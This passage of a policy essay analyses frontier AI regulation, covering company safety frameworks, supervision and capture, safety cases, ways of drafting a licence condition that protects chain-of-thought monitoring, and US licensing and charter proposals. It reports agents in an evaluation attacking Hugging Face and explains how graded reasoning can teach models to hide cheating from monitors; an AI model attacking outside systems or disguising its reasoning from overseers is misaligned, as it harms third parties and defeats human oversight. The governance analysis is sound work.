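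The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Fewer cover models that copy themselves to other computers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their own developers. Google DeepMind lists misalignment as a risk, and xAI and Naver list loss of control, but most of the others name neither.

Some practices never appear in a framework, and outsiders tend to hear of them only after something goes wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its most advanced training runs, which it had thought riskiest, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. OpenAI then widened its monitoring and kept many tasks paused until it could move them to more secure systems. Before the attack, a regulator would have had to ask about another laboratory's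 better monitoring to use it as a benchmark, and Article 91 now lets the Commission request that information.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company that writes its own safety framework can usually weaken it. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that METR examined contained conditions for halting development. In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

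Such clauses are defensible, because a careful developer that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But if every developer makes its caution depend on its rivals, the first to relax allows the others to do the same, which is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set a minimum.

Companies also replace their frameworks as they learn more. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework while tightening access to its research systems. A regulator that barred companies from changing any of their commitments would obstruct such improvements and might lead companies to commit to as little as possible.

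Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, which commits them to decide whether risks are acceptable before continuing with development or release. Dropping a pause clause from a company's own policy does not remove this commitment, although the company largely chooses what counts as acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

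### From principles towards rules

The mixture of broad duties, voluntary detail and official scrutiny resembles what Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *From Principles to Rules*. They compare high-level principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named testing protocol. Rules are easier to obey and enforce, but go out of date and encourage superficial compliance. Principles adapt better, but leave companies less certain about what they must do and are expensive to enforce. Most requirements fall between the two, and the right balance can differ between safety practices.

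They advise starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's staff. The system should probably become more rule-based over time, though they accept that some requirements could be rules from the start. The Code's reporting deadlines are an obvious candidate, because checking whether a developer reported within five days doesn't require a mature science of AI safety.

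They say this approach depends on several assumptions, and they accept that more rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. They assume that the risks change quickly, that experts understand them poorly, and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, though their incentives differ from the public's, and that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. Finally, they assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practice is adequate.

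The events of 2026 support most of the list, and the rewriting of safety promises fits the point about incentives particularly well. The assumption that regulators can judge a company's practice looks the weakest. A regulator that learns of incidents from newspapers is not yet supervising closely, and without close supervision a broad principle leaves the company to judge itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, which should help.

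A broad principle also gives a developer little fair notice of what it must do. To address this, a regulator could first issue instructions under the principle, and fine the developer only if it ignored them.

### Supervision, capture and arbitrary demands

Supervision means that officials have continuing access to a company's information and wide discretion over what to ask of it. Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that supervisors hold real power, at times with limited accountability, and often use it effectively. He would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. He concludes that supervision of frontier AI developers meets these conditions.

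The case for the first condition is strong, because a tax or a liability rule does little about a danger that neither the company nor the court understands, and a detailed rule may be obsolete within months. It is harder to establish whether supervision could work. The AI Office needs people who can examine a training run and recognise an evasive explanation, but the companies it supervises can pay such people far more.

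That shortage makes capture more likely, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, often without corruption. A supervisor who depends on a company's engineers to explain its model may gradually adopt their view of what is risky. With so few frontier developers, a supervisor may also hope to work for one of them later. Rotating staff regularly, using outside evaluators and publishing the reasons for decisions would all help, though with some loss of expertise and speed.

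Officials with discretion can also ask for too much. An AI supervisor who dislikes a developer's plans could delay a launch by sending new questions every week. The NRC's backfit rule curbed similar pressure on nuclear operators, and a version without the cost-benefit test would suit AI supervision. A supervisor would have to put each new demand in writing, explain what evidence prompted it, and let a more senior official review it.

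### Safety cases for AI models

A supervisor needs something definite to examine, and a safety case, familiar from British nuclear licensing, would provide it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) distinguish a safety case, which concerns one system, from a framework, which covers all of a company's frontier models. In a safety case, the company must show that it followed its framework and explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

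Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into four parts, which they illustrate with an imaginary model:

- *Scope.* Anyone with a free account can use the model, and a second AI system monitors activity. The case lapses once improvements in the model's capabilities exceed a stated margin.
- *Objective.* The yearly chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million.
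- *Argument.* The model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries.
- *Evidence.* Capability tests, outside attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and forecasts of how users might improve the model.

By the rule of thumb used for the 787's batteries, demonstrating from experience alone that a model meets the objective of a rate below one in 10 million a year would take 3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million years of operation without such an event. A developer can only reach a figure like this by reasoning about what the model is unable to do, so the figure depends on that reasoning, which may contain a mistake.

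Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases can create false confidence, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to make an adequate case for much more dangerous models. Two years later, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still described the debate about frontier AI safety cases as nascent. A licence could sensibly require a safety case now, but the regulator should look for flaws in its argument rather than accept it as certifying that the model is safe.

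### One practice drafted four ways

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it for signs that a model is planning to cheat or deceive. The practice that protects this monitoring applies to reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores for the results. Other AI models, called graders, often read the transcripts and assign the scores. If a grader also scores the chain of thought, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as badly as before.

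OpenAI's policy is to keep graders from scoring the chain of thought. In May 2026 it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had accidentally scored it during the training of some recent models. OpenAI argued that this had not noticeably harmed monitoring, and it kept the policy. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside safety research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

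Suppose a regulator wants to put this practice into a licence. It could draft the condition in four ways:

1. *Fixed requirement.* "No automated grader may receive a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning."
2. *Presumption.* "The licensee must not train a model in a way that teaches it to hide its reasoning from monitors. A licensee whose graders do not receive the chain of thought is presumed to comply. It may use another method if it first shows the regulator that the method protects monitoring equally well."
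3. *Dynamic reference.* "The licensee must protect the monitoring of its models' reasoning in accordance with the state of the art."
4. *Company plan.* "The licensee must publish a plan for protecting the monitoring of its models' reasoning, and must follow it."

| Test | Fixed requirement | Presumption | Dynamic reference | Company plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A general power to set safety conditions should suffice | The same | Safer if the statute expressly allows open standards | The statute should make plans enforceable |
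| Procedure | A condition for one developer, or a rule for all | Also needs a process for judging alternatives | Needs a process for announcing what is current | Needs a process for checking the plan and its changes |
| Fair notice | Clear | Clear for anyone who uses the presumption | Weak without dated official advice | As clear as the company's own drafting |
| Reasons | Why graders should not see the reasoning | Also why an alternative fails | Why a method was state of the art on that date | Why the plan was good enough |
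| Review | Straightforward | The developer can contest a refusal | A judge must defer to experts or choose between them | Outsiders may struggle to challenge a weak plan |
| Change in the science | Stays the same until the regulator amends it | Developers can propose better methods at once | Adjusts by itself, on an uncertain date | Changes when the company edits it |

An inspector could check the fixed requirement fairly easily by reading the code that sends transcripts to the graders. But OpenAI's accident would have breached it, even though OpenAI found and published the error. If the regulator fined every such breach, the next company might look less carefully for its own mistakes. The condition should therefore let the regulator reduce or waive the penalty for an accident that the developer promptly reports and corrects.

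Suppose researchers discover that models learn to disguise their reasoning even when graders see only their answers. A developer could then comply fully with the fixed requirement while its monitoring became worthless. The dynamic reference would require the developer to do more, but it would be unclear when that duty began. One laboratory might treat the first paper as decisive, while another waited for a replication. An open standard like the one in *Kalkar* is a weak basis for a fine, so the regulator should announce in writing that the old method is no longer enough before it fines anyone for using it.

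Researchers might also find a grader that reads the chain of thought and makes models more honest. The fixed requirement would forbid developers from using it until the regulator changed the licence. Under the presumption, a developer could present its evidence and ask to use the grader straight away. OpenAI's evaluations of how well monitoring works could supply some of that evidence, although the regulator should have an outsider repeat them.

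A company plan would let the developer respond fastest in either case. But unless the regulator could refuse changes to the plan, the developer could also drop the precaution when training became expensive or a rival moved ahead. An enforceable plan with no minimum content would have bound OpenAI to its policy only until OpenAI published a different one.

The presumption is the best of the four for a practice this new, provided the regulator can withdraw it, with notice, if the evidence stops supporting it. Like the EU Code, it offers companies a recognised method and leaves them free to justify another. It also shares the Code's weakness, which is that a developer in a hurry will use the recognised method even if it has a better one, because proving equivalence takes time and the regulator may reject the alternative. The regulator could reduce this problem by setting itself a deadline to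 respond and by publishing each alternative it accepts, with trade secrets removed.

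## Proposed licences and charters for frontier AI developers

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a frontier model without prior approval. Since 2023, researchers and politicians have proposed that American developers should need permission, but they disagree about who should give it and at what stage. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. The leading bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license the outside organisations that assess developers, but not the developers themselves.

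### From one licence to several

The 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring licences to deploy frontier AI models, and possibly to develop them. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would have required licences for advanced models. Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) examined what a developer should need permission to do.

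Smith divides the work into three stages: assembling the chips, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre that hosts large training runs. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith also mentions a simpler variant, a single deployment licence with conditions on how the developer trained the model. This would require two fewer applications, but the regulator would learn of careless training only after it was over.

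Later proposals specified the stages at which developers would need approval. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) would require it for the largest projects before large-scale training and again before deployment. Developers would have to supply experimental evidence of safety, as makers of new medicines and aircraft do. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three types of licence, one each for large computing clusters, training, and applications that substantially extend what a licensed model can do.

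Each extra approval gives the regulator another chance to catch a problem but also adds a decision that may be late. If two consecutive approvals took 60 days each, a developer that launched a model every four months would have an application pending almost all the time.

### The proposals of 2026

Three proposals from 2026 differ widely. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combines company safety plans with licensed assessors and emergency orders. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), from Pramila Jayapal's office, announces a plan to require every AI company to hold a federal charter. Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft bill that the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

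| | FRONTIER Act | Jayapal's charter framework | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | The assessors; large developers only register | Every AI company | Nobody; evaluators register |
| Who sets the requirements | Commerce by published rule, and developers in their own plans | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest | The statute, and developers in their own plans |
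| Can officials go beyond published rules for one developer? | Yes, by emergency order | Probably, when they approve a charter or a system | Only if a judge agrees |
| Hearing and review | An agency hearing, then a federal court | Not specified | A judge decides before the restriction starts |
| How unwritten practice enters | Through developers' plans and assessors' methods | Probably through government testing | Through evaluators' reviews |

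The conditions in these and earlier proposals fall mostly under four headings:

- *Security.* Smith suggests that developers train models only in secure facilities, limit who has access to them, watch for disloyal staff, and protect the weights in hardware.
- *Testing.* Smith wants evaluations at intervals during training, before deployment and afterwards. Jayapal would require high-risk systems to prove their safety in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).
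- *Incident reporting.* Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about events such as the theft of weights or loss of control over a model. If an incident put lives at imminent risk, it would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.
- *Shutdown.* Jayapal would let federal inspectors trigger an emergency shutdown by direct order. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

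### Licensing the assessors

The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with a developer's size. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and pay an outside auditor to check its compliance every year. It must also give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a statement identifying its owners and contacts.

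Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to refuse a properly completed filing. The specific penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year, which is also small for such a company. For other breaches of the transparency duties, the maximum is $1 million a day.

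A "very large" developer, one that has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire a licensed, independent verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. The annual auditor, which does not need a licence, checks whether the developer follows its framework.

To get a licence, an assessor must give the Under Secretary a plan that sets out its tests, its methods and how it will keep them up to date. It loses the licence if it departs from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work, or if technology makes its methods obsolete. An unwritten testing method can therefore become binding on an assessor that includes it in an approved plan, without a rule that applies to everyone. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because it does not write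 detailed technical standards into law.

The bill also brings in unwritten practice by requiring developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches and best practices. This wording resembles Germany's "generally accepted rules of technology" standard, so a better method that only one laboratory uses would not yet qualify. The Under Secretary can set minimum requirements for all frameworks after public notice and comment, but the bill provides no procedure for adding a requirement to one developer's framework. The Under Secretary can, however, order an extra assessment of one very large developer at any time.

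The bill is weak when an assessor finds a fault. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The bill penalises a developer that fails to respond, but does not list refusing the recommended correction as a violation. Commerce might be able to close this gap through its regulations. Otherwise the government would have to show that the fault also broke another duty, or wait until the fault justified an emergency order. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

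Assessors would apply an unusual standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer had left out a $1 million safeguard that would halve the risk and so avoid $5 billion of expected damage. British nuclear law would require that safeguard, because its cost is tiny compared with the reduction in risk.

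### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order may allow the model to operate only with a specified safeguard, or only for certain users. Such an order would work much like a case-specific licence condition, and no published rule would need to mention the safeguard.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requests one that day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide, and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses no later than 15 April. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings and reasons. That order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding based on current facts.

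This procedure is much fairer than the one Anthropic faced in June. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Every order would have to say what would end it. But courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear certain constitutional claims. A restriction as long as the June directive, which lasted 18 days, could therefore begin and end before a judge could consider whether the evidence supported it.

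The word "imminent" could also cause a dispute. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of several types of disaster. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away, so the Secretary could claim the power to act much earlier than the word "imminent" suggests. Developers would answer that this reading makes the word redundant. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would decide the question without deferring to the Secretary's interpretation.

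Section 8 would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another directive like the one in June, because Commerce could again cite foreign military intelligence as its reason.

### Charters for AI companies

Jayapal compares her charters to those of national banks. The Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official, charters national banks. But under Jayapal's framework, Congress itself would approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Every company would need reapproval after ten years.

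Congress has directly chartered large companies before. The charter of the first Bank of the United States expired in 1811 after the Senate split evenly and the Vice President voted against renewal. In 1832 President Jackson vetoed a new charter for the second Bank. An AI company chartered this way could lose its right to operate in the same manner, and it would have few grounds to sue because Congress does not have to explain its votes and is not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act.

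The framework's conditions cover much more than catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast lists board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, quarterly certifications that executives sign under penalty of perjury, and limits on the use of copyrighted work. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal has confirmed Amazon Web Services would have to choose between the two.

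High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. This would be a licence in the full sense, and Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that the government could also punish the worst conduct by revoking a company's charter. But the framework does not define "AI company", specify a hearing for a company that loses its charter, or establish whether an official could refuse a system for a reason not found in any published rule. The eventual bill would need to settle these questions.

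### A judge instead of a licence

Anthropic's draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The government could halt a model only if the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

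Only Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. This could be quick, because the ordinary rules of federal procedure let a judge issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. The bigger problem is that the list of dangers is short. According to Baker Botts, it would not cover help with a nerve agent, whereas the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

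Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design because it lost access to its own market after a letter from the Commerce Secretary. In July, disagreements with the company reportedly delayed a separate Senate bill by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, an aggregator's digest of a Punchbowl report, Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks but objected to giving Commerce a continuing injunction power. Anthropic's interest does not make the argument for judges wrong. American free-speech law has also traditionally required censors to prove their case in court.

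### Prospects in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues describe a Politico report that, by 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only less strict state laws, and would add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

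Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so an override would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

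Jayapal's charter plan was still a framework rather than a bill at the end of November, and Anthropic's text was an early private draft. Some Democrats want to go further than either. Crowell & Moring reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public from AI risks.

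### When a licence restricts speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that require people to get permission before they speak, which lawyers call prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner in Baltimore showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The state admitted that its censors would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court still overturned his conviction because the procedure was defective. Under *Freedman*, a censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove that the film is not protected by the First Amendment. The court must then decide promptly.

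A licensing law needs definite standards as well as a prompt procedure. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide who could place newspaper racks on public property and attach any other terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down this power by four votes to three, because a mayor with so much discretion could favour friendly newspapers and nobody could prove it. The newspaper could sue without first applying for a permit.

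The mayor's power is worded much like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to impose requirements it thinks "necessary or desirable" on reactors. That wording is legally acceptable for reactors because running one is not speech. If releasing a model is speech, a court could strike down an AI licensing law that used the same wording, even before the regulator had refused anyone a licence.

It remains uncertain whether an AI model is protected speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew the decision for a rehearing and never issued a final ruling. Two other appeals courts later accepted that computer code can be protected speech, though one of them, the Second Circuit, allowed more regulation of what code does than of what it communicates. Model weights are mostly useful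 for what they do, and people cannot read them as an argument. But a developer makes many choices about how its model should answer, and users have their own right to receive information.

A model's answers look more like ordinary speech than its weights do. But in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

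A narrow law could probably survive even if courts give models some protection. A licence for large training runs that required guards, access controls and secure hardware would have little to do with expression. *Lakewood* distinguished newspaper permits from building permits, which officials can rarely use to censor speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system not based on the content of speech did not need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards but still needed adequate standards.

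A licence to release a model is harder to defend, especially if the test concerns what the model tells people. Congress could improve the law's chances in court by naming the dangers in the statute, such as help with a listed pathogen, and by publishing the pass mark. The regulator would have to decide within a fixed period or go to court, where it would bear the burden of proof. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even though the ban restricted speech based on its content. Preventing mass deaths is at least as strong a reason to restrict speech. A law that also tested a chatbot's political opinions, as China's standard does, would have almost no chance of being upheld.

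Of the three proposals, Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* best because the government must go to court before it can halt a model. The FRONTIER Act is more open to challenge under *Freedman* because a provisional order could last 45 days without ordinary court review. In 1971 the Supreme Court read a customs law on obscene imports as giving the government 14 days to start proceedings. The bill preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly preserve a claim that a particular order violates free speech. An amendment could easily add that claim.

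*Lakewood* also accepted that well-established practice can supply limits missing from a licensing law's text. An established regulator with a consistent record might use this to defend a vague condition, but a new AI regulator would have no record, so its statute would have to be clearer from the start.

### How much Congress may delegate

Critics might also object that Congress cannot leave such important choices to an agency. The Supreme Court requires a statute to give the agency an "intelligible principle", but 1935 is the only year in which it struck down federal laws for lacking one. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld by six to three the Federal Communications Commission's power to set telephone companies' payments into a universal service fund. The FRONTIER Act's standard, which compares benefits with catastrophic risk, would very likely be definite enough under these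 decisions.

Private assessors raise a further question, because Congress may not simply let private parties regulate others. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed a private company to calculate the payments because the Commission kept the final decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor likewise recommends corrections, but only the Secretary can issue an order. Letting assessors veto a release would close the bill's enforcement gap but weaken its legal defence. Congress could avoid this problem by letting the Under Secretary make an assessor's recommendation binding after hearing from the developer.

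### Permission before harm

Smith warned that complicated or overbroad licensing could lock in the dominance of a few companies. This is a serious objection to Jayapal's framework, under which even a small start-up would need a charter. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act, because only companies with billions of dollars in revenue would need a licensed assessor.

Those companies could still face a shortage of assessors. The duty to hire one begins a year after Commerce licenses the first assessor able to take a client, even if that assessor cannot serve every company. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator's newsletter, imagines a market with three qualified assessors and nine-month waits, and argues that scarcity could have the same effect as a ban. Congress could reduce this danger by suspending the duty for any developer that every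 licensed assessor had turned away.

Capture is harder to prevent. A very large developer would choose and pay the organisation that judges it, so an assessor might worry that strict reports would send clients to its competitors. The bill bars a developer from tying the annual auditor's fee to the result, but leaves Commerce to write the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for licensed assessors. It also protects assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. An assessor would therefore fear losing its licence more than having to pay victims. According to the same newsletter, Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review. That would remove the commercial pressure, but the government would have to recruit experts whom the companies also want to hire.

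The case for requiring permission is strongest where later action cannot undo the harm, as when a developer publishes a model's weights and cannot recall the copies. An emergency power also helps only if officials learn of the danger in time, whereas a developer that needs approval has a reason to show them its evidence. The case is less clear for more ordinary harms. Jayapal begins The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) with the death of a 19-year-old who had asked ChatGPT about drugs. She blames the chatbot's false medical information and its failure to alert anyone. A published safety rule or a lawsuit could address such failures without requiring every AI company to hold a charter.

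The argument over catastrophic risk depends partly on how common dangerous models are and how many of them a review would detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a review delays each model at a cost of $1 billion in lost benefits, and detects half of the models that would otherwise cause $1 trillion of damage. If one model in 500 is that dangerous, the expected saving per model is 1/500 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $1 billion, which equals the cost of the delay. The review is worthwhile if dangerous models are more common than that. If it detects only 5 per cent of them, at least one model in 50 must be that dangerous to justify the same delay. Nobody knows the true proportion, but a regulator could partly measure the detection rate by giving its testers models with deliberately hidden dangers.
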